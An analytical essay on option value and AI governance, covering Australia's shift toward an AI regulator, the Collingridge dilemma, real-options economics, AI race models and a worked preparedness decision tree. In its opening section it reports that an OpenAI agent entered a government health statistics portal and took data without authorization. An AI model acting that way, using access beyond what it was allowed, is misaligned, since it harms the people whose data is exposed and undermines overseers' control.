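# Option value and investing now in the capacity to act later on AI

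## What it means to buy the ability to act later

Option value is the value of being able to do something later without being obliged to. In artificial intelligence (AI) policy, people use the idea to argue for spending now on laws, staff, technical features and agreements that would let a government act fast if AI turned out to be dangerous, and would go mostly unused if it did not. Economists call such a purchase a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to take a real-world action later, usually in return for an earlier and smaller outlay.

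Australia is a fairly clean example. On 2 December 2025 its government released a National AI Plan and confirmed that it would not introduce the mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI it had explored. Legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) reported that day that the government considered existing law sufficient and thought a new AI Safety Institute could help with any smaller changes needed to address specific harms. Whatever ministers privately expected, they acted like a government that doubted AI would become dangerous soon. They promised A$29.9 million to launch the institute in early 2026, according to IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) pointed out in *Australia's official plan for AI safety* that in early March the institute was still recruiting and the government had scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI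 experts.

Then, on 18 June 2026, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got into a government health statistics portal and took information without authorization. OpenAI told the government in September. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator with power to penalise the companies that build the most advanced models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is not clear the breach broke any Australian law, which counts against the view that existing law is enough. The announcement came without draft legislation, a start date or thresholds for deciding which companies and models the rules would cover, as the law firm Piper Alderman noted the next day in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Within a year,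 the government had gone from seeing no need for new powers to wanting them, but it does not have them yet.

### The parts of an option

The *outlay* is what a government pays at the start. Australia's outlay of A$29.9 million paid for knowledge through its AI Safety Institute, whose goals include testing new models and supporting regulators as risks emerge. This is useful, but it gives nobody any power over a developer.

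The *holding cost* is the money, staff time and political effort needed each year to keep the option usable. For a testing institute, most of this would be salaries. The rest is harder to budget for, because someone has to persuade each new minister that a team with no current crisis to handle still deserves its funding.

A *trigger* is the condition that permits or requires the government to use what it has bought. It has no effect until somebody reports that the condition has been met. Australia's trigger was the June breach, which the government did not know about for three months.

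*Lead time* is the time between deciding to act and being able to. Australia's lead time began on 10 November 2026. Officials still have to consult and draft a law, parliament has to pass it, and somebody has to hire the regulator's staff.

To *exercise* an option is to use it. The new regulator would do this by demanding an incident report, for example, or imposing a fine. The institute has been called on sooner and more quietly, because the government wants it to supply the regulator's technical expertise. The institute can be seen as an option on an option. The money spent in 2025 should make the regulator quicker to build, and the regulator will itself be a standing ability to act.

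Finally, an option has an *expiry*, the point after which acting no longer helps. Unlike a financial option, an option to govern a technology usually has no stated expiry date. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes how, when harms cascade through a complex system, an early intervention based on little information might prevent the harm, while a later one based on much better information might have no effect. The Australian breach is a small example, because the information taken in June has since become public and no regulator can make it private again.

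These parts fit together in a simple condition. Let K be the date on which a government learns of a danger, D the time it takes to decide, L the lead time, and E the date of expiry. Acting helps only if

K + D + L < E.

In Australia, K came about three months after the event, D took another six to ten weeks, and L is unknown. Most preparation shortens one of these three. A duty to report incidents brings K forward, a trigger agreed in advance shortens D, and staff and legal powers already in place shorten L. A government can do all this without knowing E, but if it has no view at all about E, it cannot say how much shortening is worth paying for.

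### Acting now, waiting, and waiting while preparing

A government can act now by imposing a rule today, as Australia's abandoned guardrails would have done. It can wait without preparing, in the belief that there will be time later. Or it can wait while preparing, which also leaves developers mostly alone but spends public money so that the government could later regulate quickly and competently. Winter and Bullock (2026) urge governments to take this third course in *Radical Optionality*.

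People can mistake preparing to act for regulating now, or for doing nothing. To a company, a bill that creates a dormant power can look like covert regulation, since a minister could activate it the following week. To a campaigner who wants restrictions, a government that funds a testing institute can seem to be doing nothing, since no developer has to change its plans. A useful test is what the government could do within a month of changing its mind. In November 2026, Australia had an institute to consult but still had to write the law that would oblige developers to report incidents or open their models to independent evaluation. By that test, its 2025 plan prepared some of the expertise it would need but hardly any of the legal power.

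In one of the futures set out in its *Summary* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, distinguishes between the ability to restrict AI and the use of that ability. The "off switch" is an internationally built capacity to monitor and restrict AI at some point in the future. It could eventually lead to a "halt", which is a moratorium on frontier development. Someone can support building the off switch and still doubt that it should ever be used.

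Acting and preparing sometimes overlap. Gibson and Tang, at Harvard Kennedy School, treat AI regulation as an investment that includes real options to delay, expand, revise or abandon the rule as evidence comes in. On that view, a mild rule with a serious review clause is both an action now and an investment in the capacity to act later. They also hold that the possibility of near-existential harm justifies erring on the side of caution, so an options approach need not favor delay.

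In *Planning and Preparedness*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, say a common finding across their work on advanced AI is that people have to develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it comes. The London think tank Chatham House argues that starting early also has a political advantage, because states can begin drafting a framework for a crisis while putting off the most contentious questions and the immediate demand for money. That seems right about the drafting, but without a crisis states can also easily leave the plan unfunded, and the questions they put off, such as who enforces it, are the ones that matter when a crisis comes.

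Governments have reason to invest in this capacity now because forecasts of AI differ by more than the time it takes to build a response. Winter and Bullock, writing in April 2026, assume only a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They allow that progress may instead plateau. They also cite a scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, in which the United States government takes over AI development in a crash programme starting in perhaps 2027 or 2028. A government reading these forecasts in late 2026 could have about a year to prepare, about a decade, or no need to prepare at all. Winter and Bullock think that building the institutions takes years, so a government that waits for forecasters to agree will start too late if the earliest date is right,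 but one that acts on that date will have regulated a danger that never arrived if progress plateaus.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The difficulty is much older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

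Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908, as the philosopher Marvin Croy retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, decades later, hardly anyone could change the system that produced them, because the car had become entrenched. Other technologies grow up around a successful one and come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others.

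Genus and Stirling complain, with some justification, that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, which is also useful here. He thought competition between firms or nations made a technology harder to steer, because rivals concentrate on perfecting one approach and stop looking at others. He distrusted experts commissioned by the organisations with the most at stake. He also used cases such as nuclear power and the American space shuttle to identify warning signs of inflexibility: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, all of which a large AI data centre would show.

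Writers on AI usually pair the dilemma with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) does this, and cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became clear only after companies had deployed it widely.

Collingridge's remedy for his dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. He had little faith in better prediction, because he thought people who decide about a new technology act under ignorance: they cannot list the possible futures, let alone attach probabilities to them. If an easily corrected decision is wrong, people find out quickly and cheaply, the error does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it takes little time or money. He regarded preferring such decisions as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to steer and to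 keeping future options open. Where nobody can tell in advance what a correction will cost, he advised choosing the course with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if it proves mistaken. He also admitted that flexibility is generally expensive.

In AI policy, an option is an attempt to soften the late half of the dilemma. It makes control in 2030 faster and less costly than it would otherwise have been, though a government in 2026 still won't know what the harms of 2030 will be.

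But the preparation can itself be a mistake, so Collingridge's test applies to it too. He described a trap in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast generous demand just in case and expanded supply to match. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, so demand rose and the forecasts looked correct. A safety agency could fall into a similar trap if it justified its size by the number of minor incidents it went looking for. Small outlays that a later government can cancel are safer in this respect than one large apparatus.

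Croy objects more fundamentally that if nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could put a price on monitoring it either, so the advice to buy flexibility comes with no way of deciding how much to buy. He also argues that it isn't enough to say mistakes are bound to happen, since they might be trivial or rare. The advice to "keep your options open" is close to empty, because every decision closes some options and opens others. People want to keep the desirable options, and identifying those takes some ability to predict. He adds that when time is short, as in the race to the Moon or the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be the reasonable one.

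This criticism of Collingridge seems correct, but it weakens the case for preparing less than one might expect. Croy still sees a place for flexibility. He argues that prediction comes in degrees (the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908) and that, while knowledge is scarce, people should always include some correctable paths among those they pursue. AI in 2026 falls somewhere between these two cases. Governments have already seen an agent break into a public system and a company take three months to tell them, so they know at least one kind of event worth preparing for. They cannot know how bad later ones will be or when they will come. Buying an option therefore still requires a forecast, but a much weaker one than acting now does. A government needs to believe only that serious danger has a fair chance of arriving before the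 government could build a response from nothing.

Genus and Stirling raise a separate problem that more forecasting would not fix. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in correcting it, but he never explained how to decide who they are or how to give them influence against powerful interests. An option always belongs to somebody, and a dormant power over AI companies would belong to whoever holds office when it is triggered. A citizen may reasonably want to know who that could be before paying for it.

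### What a government can buy

The main options that people propose for AI are these:

- Reserve legal powers: authority that a legislature grants in advance and a government may use only if a stated condition is met.
- Rights to information: duties on developers to report incidents, test results or security measures, so that officials learn of a danger early.
- Chip features: functions built into AI chips that would let an authority check or limit their use later.
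- Access agreements: terms on which outside testers may examine a developer's models, settled before anyone urgently needs to.
- Experts on call: people with the technical skill, and where necessary the security clearance, who have agreed to help at short notice.
- Crisis plans: written and rehearsed decisions about who does what, and in which order, when something goes wrong.

These capacities depend on one another. A ministry can't make much use of the power to stop a company from training a model if nobody there can tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. Excellent testers can't do much either if developers are allowed to refuse to show them the model.

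## Theory: when uncertainty favours waiting and when it favours preparing

The economic theory of option value began with decisions about land. A government can develop a wild valley now or wait. Development cannot be undone, but a government that waits may learn what the wild valley is worth and can still develop it later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that a government which bases this decision on average forecasts, and ignores what it might learn, will choose the irreversible course too often. Henry's example was whether to destroy public forest for a ring road around Paris.

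This irreversibility result holds even for a government that is not averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome, because waiting lets it use new information before it builds something it cannot undo. The OECD lists three conditions for the result, which are an uncertain outcome, an irreversible action and an opportunity to learn more before committing. Without that opportunity, the government would face the same uncertain decision later.

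The result is also fairly modest. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the prospect of learning never makes waiting worse, but the government may still gain more by going ahead. The original result concerns all-or-nothing choices, and Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions change when a government can develop a little at a time. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people strongly prefer to keep their consumption even over time. Since most AI rules can be stricter or looser, the theory gives a government a reason to look for option value but does not guarantee that waiting is best.

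### The investment rule

Financial economists reached a similar conclusion about business investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, starts from two facts about most investments: the firm cannot get its money back, and it can usually wait for news about prices and costs before spending it. The simple textbook advice is to invest when the expected benefits exceed the cost. In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck replied that a firm which invests also gives up the chance to wait, and should count that loss as part of the cost. In the standard case, the firm should invest only when the project is worth at least

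cost × b / (b − 1).

Here b is the positive root of ½s²b(b − 1) + gb − r = 0, where s is the volatility of the project's value, g its growth rate and r the discount rate. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) illustrates the rule with a discount rate of 10 per cent and growth of 2.5 per cent a year. A project with 20 per cent volatility then has to be worth about 1.9 times its cost before the firm should invest. If volatility is 40 per cent and the average forecast is unchanged, the project has to be worth about 2.9 times its cost.

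The quantity that matters for policy is quasi-option value, which is the expected value of choosing after learning, minus the best expected value of choosing before:

quasi-option value = E[max V] − max E[V],

where V is the value of each possible action and E is the average over what might turn out to be true. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that economists have used two slightly different measures. The formula above is in substance Dixit and Pindyck's. Arrow and Fisher compared two decision-makers who both wait, only one of whom expects to learn anything. The two measures can differ when a project is worth doing even without new information, but they give the same number in the example that follows.

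### An invented example

Suppose a government is considering a strict rule on AI. There is a 0.3 chance that the harm is real, in which case the rule is worth +100. Otherwise, the rule is worth −60. The government could instead wait to find out whether the harm is real and impose the rule only if it is. If it has to start from nothing at that point, half the benefit will be lost before the rule takes effect. It can avoid that delay by spending 5 in advance to build the capacity to act.

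| Course | Harm is real (0.3) | Harm is not real (0.7) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the rule now | 100 | −60 | −12 |
| Never impose it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, if acting later took no time | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Wait unprepared | 50 | 0 | 15 |
| Wait with capacity | 95 | −5 | 25 |

Without learning, the government's best choice is to do nothing, which is worth 0. Quasi-option value would be 30 if acting later took no time, but lead time cuts it to 15. Building capacity now restores the other 15 at a cost of 5, so the government gains 10 by preparing.

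The ranking depends on the chance of harm. At these values, waiting unprepared is best when that chance is below 10 per cent, because the government would seldom need the capacity. Imposing the rule now is best above about 92 per cent. Between those figures, the government does best to wait and prepare. The range is wide because the capacity costs little compared with the loss that delay would cause. If the capacity cost 20 instead of 5, a government that puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent should not buy it. The example also assumes that the capacity still works when the government needs it and that ministers then use it. A serious valuation would assign a probability to each.

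### What lead time does to the case for waiting

In the example, lead time was a simple deduction, but it can also change how much uncertainty matters. Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014), in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty*, modelled a planner who has to match electricity supply to unpredictable demand. A small wind farm may take a year to build, a gas turbine three, and a nuclear plant eight to ten. The planner should pay close attention to volatility when projects are quick to build, but for slow projects volatility hardly matters compared with the trend in demand, and a mistake about the trend does much more harm.

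When capacity takes little time to build, uncertainty discourages investment, as Dixit and Pindyck would expect. When it takes long enough, moderate uncertainty encourages investment but high uncertainty discourages it, according to *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008). One reason is that a firm that waits for good news has nothing to sell when the news comes, and the better the news, the more it loses while it builds. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* describes an extreme case, in which the building time exceeds a threshold and the discount rate is zero. The best plan is then the same as if the future were certain.

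Aid and colleagues note that uncertainty encourages investment only for some parameter values, and then only slightly. In one earlier set of simulations, multiplying uncertainty by five moved the investment threshold by 1 per cent. So a long lead time mostly weakens the argument for waiting, and rarely makes uncertainty a reason to hurry. For a government that would need years to build a regulator, the spread of AI forecasts matters less than whether AI is trending towards systems that need regulating.

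### Two readings of the same theory

In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills. He thinks waiting is often the best response to a widening gap between technology and law, whereas people who worry about this "pacing problem" want lawmakers to close the gap. Regulators can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more, a choice he calls a "regulatory real option". A new rule uses up that option, so its benefits have to cover the lost flexibility as well as the ordinary costs.

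He admits that waiting has a downside for companies, because the government's option to regulate later leaves them unsure what the rules will be. Large technology firms often ask for federal rules for this reason, because one known burden is easier to plan for than many state laws and lawsuits. But he thinks badly designed state laws, passed in a hurry to give firms certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

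Winter and Bullock begin from much the same theory and conclude that governments should spend heavily. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society should best handle them.
- A technology this powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
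- The institutions to provide that oversight take years to build.

The first three are compatible with Rinehart's advice. A government could accept all three and still wait, if it could build what it needed once the danger was clear. The fourth makes it harmful to wait without preparing.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest, since Winter and Bullock also oppose writing detailed rules too early. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete, and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. In the example, a rule that becomes outdated in this way corresponds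 to the −60, or at least fails to deliver its +100.

Winter and Bullock disagree with Rinehart about which decisions are hard to reverse. Rinehart has in mind a law that regulators cannot easily undo, but the same theory applies to a binding decision not to regulate. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out of a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock observe that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it would probably not have reversed such a ban. A legislature that leaves a bill unpassed keeps the option to act later, unless it also forbids later bills. If the irreversible step is a company's release of a dangerous model, Arrow and Fisher's argument favours holding back the release, which is the opposite of the conclusion Rinehart draws from the theory.

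Rinehart disagrees most with Winter and Bullock about lead time. Rinehart answers the argument that waiting is too risky for governments by listing what American officials already have: more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, consumer protection law, powers to recall products, and a body of court cases. If those tools would work, lead time is short and new capacity would do little to reduce it. In the example, an outlay of 5 pays for itself only if the delay would eliminate more than a sixth of the rule's benefit. Winter and Bullock reply that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years.

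Australia took a position close to Rinehart's in 2025 and abandoned it within a year. This is one country and one fairly minor breach, and American agencies are larger, but it suggests that the number of legal documents is a poor guide to lead time. Lead time depends on whether any of those documents would let an official inspect a model or stop its release next month, and Rinehart does not show that one would.

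The other disagreement is about whether the government will learn the truth in time without trying to find out. Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the valley would arrive by itself. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. An oil company, for instance, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was often more relevant to environmental harm, because scientists can study a forest without anyone cutting it down, but they stressed that somebody has to pay for the research.

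AI fits neither description neatly. Some of its risks may appear only in use. In an interview quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the only appropriate way to address these is to "ship product and learn". Other risks can be found by testing before release. In both cases the developer is likely to know first, and the government may find out months later, as Australia's did, or not at all. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning and broken no law.

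Suppose, in the example, that the government has only an even chance of learning the truth unaided, and that it does nothing if it learns nothing. Waiting unprepared is then worth 7.5 instead of 15. Capacity that removes the delay but brings no information is worth 10, only slightly more than waiting unprepared. Capacity that also brought certain knowledge of the harm, for the same outlay of 5, would be worth 25. That gap supports Winter and Bullock's decision to put information powers high on their list. Such powers need not be burdensome. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden, and later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Rinehart is close to this position himself, since he writes that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", and detection requires capacity.

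Winter and Bullock overreach on how much to spend. They set almost no limit on the money or political effort a government should commit, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of a useful effect would justify it many times over. The example does not support this. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the harm is real, capacity costing 5 has a net value of zero, while waiting unprepared is worth 2.5. Their conclusion holds if a timely rule is worth 10,000 instead of 100, because capacity is then worth 495 and waiting 250. It therefore depends mostly on the size of the stakes, which they take from their first assumption, and they say that justifying that assumption is beyond their essay. Even if the stakes are enormous, a willingness to spend almost anything does not help a minister choose which capacity to buy first.

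### When rivals will not wait

The discussion so far has assumed that the government is free to wait. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, showed that when moving first brings an advantage, the fear that a rival will do so can reduce or eliminate the value of waiting. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, applies this idea to a race between two states to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. Tan wants to explain why the United States and China are speeding up when, under ordinary option theory, such uncertainty should make them hesitate.

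In the model, AGI is a prize worth V, and deploying it costs I. With probability s the system is safe. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe that costs each state C. The probability of safety rises with the time spent on research. In the strict version, the winner takes the whole prize:

- the leader's payoff is sV − (1 − s)C − I;
- the follower's payoff is −(1 − s)C.

Each state compares its expected payoff from leading with its expected payoff from following. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out, and a state prefers to lead whenever sV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. If V = 100, C = 200, I = 10 and s = 0.5, the leader expects −60 and the follower −100, so both states race, even though the leader also expects to be worse off than if nobody deployed anything. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the suicide region.

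A warning shot, meaning a disaster serious enough to frighten people but short of catastrophe, does not help in this model. It may convince both states that C is larger than they thought, but C cancels out. It can even speed up the race if each state believes its own system would be safer than its rival's, because a worse catastrophe then gives each a stronger reason to get there first. Tan concludes that a warning shot works only if it is bad enough to make governments change the payoffs themselves.

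That conclusion depends on what the states learn from the accident. Tan assumes they learn about how bad a catastrophe would be. They could equally learn that safe deployment is less likely than either had believed, and s, the chance of safety, does not cancel out. With the numbers above, neither state would gain by leading if both came to think that chance was below 10 per cent.

The comparison also leaves out what the states could gain by waiting together. If both held off until the chance of safety reached 90 per cent, the leader would expect +60 and the follower −20, both much better than in the race. Waiting still has value, but neither state can gain it while it expects the other to move. The incentive to go first also depends heavily on the assumption that the loser gets nothing. If the two states shared the prize equally, neither would have any reason to go first.

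Tan derives three remedies from the equations. Governments could make the leader alone bear part of the loss from any catastrophe, share the prize, or verify how close each rival is to deploying. Verification is the remedy closest to preparing. A leader who can see that its rival is years behind can put safety first. Near the end of the race, though, the same knowledge might provoke a state that is about to lose into deploying an unsafe system. A government that takes the model seriously would spend less on domestic readiness and more on monitoring that a rival would also trust.

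### Approving in stages

Guerreiro and colleagues model one regulator and one developer. The developer is more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society and ignores most of the harm to other people. It can release its system to everyone at once or test it first on a limited group of users. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the system is. In a second period, the developer either releases the system fully or withdraws it.

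Without regulation, the developer releases too soon. With 99 households, it will skip testing even when uncertainty about harm to others is up to a hundred times higher than a planner who counted everyone's losses would accept. Economists usually recommend a tax in such cases, but a tax on actual damage fails here because an optimistic developer expects to owe little. A tax set in advance would have to correct for the developer's optimism, which the regulator cannot observe, and the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic than it is to pay less.

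In the model, approval in two stages reaches the social optimum, which a tax proportional to the number of users generally cannot. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or to require a test of a stated size. Once the results are in, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal.

The result relies on the strong assumption that a system withdrawn after the first period does no further harm. This is reasonable for a faulty product on a company's own servers, but not for a model that anyone can download or stolen data that has become public. Guerreiro and colleagues report that other economists' conclusions also differ depending on whether adoption can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) find reasons to delay adoption while uncertainty about disasters resolves, whereas Gans (2024) finds reasons to speed it up to learn about the social costs, provided that adoption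 can be reversed.

The model also assumes that the regulator has, from the start, the staff to design a test and the legal power to order a withdrawal. Winter and Bullock argue that governments do not have these yet. Two-stage approval is therefore better read as a description of what a regulator could do with this capacity than as an alternative to building it.

Tewari, who works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, asks whether a company should deploy the technology now, wait, or run a pilot. Deploying earns money immediately but commits the company to a system that may soon be outdated. Waiting costs nothing, but the company learns nothing about its own needs. A pilot costs a little and leaves the company better able to use later systems. More uncertainty raises the value of both waiting and piloting but doesn't change the value of deploying. A pilot is better than waiting only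 when the expected value of what the company learns exceeds the pilot's cost.

In one of Tewari's illustrations, where a system installed today would capture only a fifth of future progress, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and deploying −0.098. If the system could capture four fifths, deploying would be worth 0.358 and would be the best option. The numbers are invented, and the model includes rivals only as a simple deduction from the value of delay. It also concerns firms, which choose for their own profit, not regulators.

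A government testing team or small reporting scheme resembles a pilot, and its value depends on whether what officials learn will still apply to later models. Staff who can design tests and handle companies' secrets will remain largely useful when the technology changes, but those trained only to check one model against one benchmark may not. Faster progress could therefore be a reason to postpone detailed rules and spend more on general skills.

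### When a choice counts as an option

People can describe almost any delay as keeping options open. Adner and Levinthal (2004), as summarised by Tewari, argue that a decision made in steps is a real option only if the holder has a credible right to act later, a limit on its possible losses, and a meaningful choice about whether to use that right.

The demand for a credible right poses a difficulty for Rinehart, because a regulator can hold authority in reserve only if it already has that authority. If no law gives officials power over a developer, a government that waits can only ask its legislature for such a law, which the legislature may refuse or take years to pass.

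Winter and Bullock have a harder time guaranteeing a limit on losses. A reporting scheme can waste its budget and a little of the companies' time. A broad emergency power could do much more damage if misused, so they do not propose expanding such powers.

For the later decision to be meaningful, officials need to know what evidence would make them act and what would make them close the programme. Tewari says the same of pilots, which can otherwise become a permanent expense. Australia's institute met only the condition that losses be limited, since it came with a small budget but no power over developers and no trigger for a decision.

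## A worked decision tree for a preparedness investment

A decision tree can include two risks that the example of the strict AI rule left out. Capacity may have decayed by the time a government needs it, and ministers may fail to use it. The analyst draws each choice and each chance event as a branch, gives every chance branch a probability, and values a choice by averaging its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. All figures in the tree below are invented.

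### Building the tree

Suppose a government is deciding whether to pay for five years of readiness against a dangerous AI system. The money might buy a testing team, a reserve legal power and a rehearsed plan.

1. There is a 5 per cent chance that the need arises within the five years. A timely response would then avert $120 billion of loss, after subtracting what the response itself costs.
2. If the need arises, there is a 0.5 chance that ministers use the capacity. This is its exercise probability. They might doubt the evidence, or argue about who should decide.
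3. Staff leave and plans go out of date, so the capacity achieves only 0.7 of what it could have achieved when new.
4. If no need arises, there is still a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, in which the government acts anyway and does $5 billion of damage.
5. Holding costs come to $1 billion over the five years, whatever happens.

Compared with doing nothing, preparing can end in four ways:

| What happens | Probability | Outcome ($bn) |
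|---|---|---|
| Danger, and ministers act | 0.025 | 84 − 1 = 83 |
| Danger, and ministers do not act | 0.025 | −1 |
| No danger, but a false alarm | 0.095 | −5 − 1 = −6 |
| No danger and no action | 0.855 | −1 |

The average, in billions of dollars, is

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 120 − 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 − 1 = 0.625.

Preparing is therefore worth $625 million more than doing nothing, but the government loses money in 97.5 per cent of cases. It is also nearly four times as likely to use the capacity by mistake as against a real danger. The purchase makes sense only because the rare success is so valuable. An auditor examining the programme after five years would almost certainly find that it had cost more than it had achieved, even if the government had been right to buy it.

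An advocate who assumed that ministers would certainly use the capacity when it was needed, that it would not decay and that there would be no false alarms would value the same programme at 0.05 × 120 − 1 = $5 billion, eight times as much. The chance that ministers hesitate accounts for $3 billion of the difference, decay for $0.9 billion and false alarms for just under $0.5 billion.

These calculations omit discounting. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, sets a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year after inflation, at which £1,000 in five years' time is worth £842 today. The costs and benefits here fall within the same five years, so discounting would shrink them all by similar amounts and hardly affect the decision.

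### How wrong the figures can be

Nobody knows the true exercise probability of an AI emergency power. It is easier to ask how low it could be before the government should keep its money. HM Treasury calls such a threshold a switching value and expects officials to calculate switching values for any option they recommend. These are the values at which preparing is worth exactly nothing, changing one assumption at a time:

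| Assumption | Value in the tree | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of need | 5% | 3.5% |
| Exercise probability | 50% | 35% |
| Readiness after decay | 70% | 49% |
| Loss averted | $120bn | $84bn |
| Chance of a false alarm | 10% | 23% |
| Cost of a false alarm | $5bn | $11.6bn |
| Holding costs | $1bn | $1.6bn |

These margins could disappear if several assumptions were wrong at once. If the response averted 20 per cent less than planned and holding costs were 30 per cent higher, preparing would lose about $95 million. Such optimistic errors are common enough that HM Treasury tells officials to raise their cost estimates and lower their benefit estimates at the outset.

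Raising the exercise probability by ten percentage points is worth $420 million, so a government could reasonably spend a good deal on rehearsals or on agreeing a trigger in advance. A looser trigger would also make false alarms more likely. If it raised the exercise probability from 50 to 80 per cent, the government would still gain as long as the chance of a false alarm stayed below about 37 per cent. At these values, the exercise probability and the chance of a false alarm trade off almost one for one, because a false alarm costs much less than a failure to act when needed, but the occasions for one are nineteen times as likely.

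The tree also assumes that an unprepared government would avert none of the loss. Rinehart, who thinks existing American law already provides strong tools, would dispute that. If improvised action would avert a tenth of the loss on average, not preparing would be worth $600 million, and preparing would be worth only $25 million more. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, argue that an unprepared government may respond late and with clumsy, overly harsh rules. If an unprepared government were just as prone to expensive false alarms as a prepared one, false alarms would no longer count against preparing, and the value of preparing would rise to $1.1 billion.

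A power may also do some good even if no one uses it. In *Primary and secondary legislation*, Cave and Gibson (2023) discuss powers that ministers hold as a "strategic reserve" and warn that an official assessment generally cannot capture their deterrent effect. This effect could be large in the tree. If the power made developers careful enough to cut the chance of need from 5 to 4.5 per cent, preparing would be worth about $1 billion.

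### Adding the choice to act now

The government could instead impose strict rules today. Suppose these cost $10 billion whatever happens and avert the full loss if the danger is real. If p is the chance of need, the three choices are worth, in billions of dollars:

- doing nothing: 0;
- preparing: 42p − 0.5(1 − p) − 1, or 42.5p − 1.5;
- acting now: 120p − 10.

| Chance of need | Do nothing | Prepare | Act now |
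|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | −0.65 | −7.6 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.625 | −4 |
| 10% | 0 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 15% | 0 | 4.875 | 8 |

Preparing is the best of the three options only when p is between about 3.5 and 11 per cent. Someone who puts the danger at 4 per cent can therefore support the same programme as someone who puts it at 10 per cent, but a person who puts it at 2 per cent should oppose the programme, and one who puts it at 20 per cent should want rules now.

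The upper limit depends on a generous assumption about how well today's rules would work, since lawmakers may aim them at the wrong danger. If the rules would avert only half the loss, preparing remains the best option until p reaches about 49 per cent. A lower exercise probability, by contrast, weakens the case for preparing. Rules already in force do not require a future minister to make a brave decision, so the less a government trusts its successors, the stronger its reason to act now. If the exercise probability is below about 21 per cent, preparing is not the best of the three options, whatever the chance of need.

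### Trees, lattices and formulas

Financial analysts have more elaborate ways of valuing options, and most of these methods depend on replication. If a mixture of shares and borrowing always pays what an option pays, the two should have the same price, because otherwise traders could profit without risk.

Cave and Gibson apply this to legislation. In 2023 Gibson chaired the British committee that checks the government's impact assessments, and Cave was a member, though they wrote in a personal capacity. In their example, a measure costs £125 million and next year will bring benefits of either £200 million or £80 million, which are equally likely. They suppose that a share priced at £120 today will be worth £200 if the benefits are high and £80 if they are low. A million shares would be worth the same as the benefits in either case, so the benefits are worth £120 million today, and enacting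 the measure now would lose £5 million.

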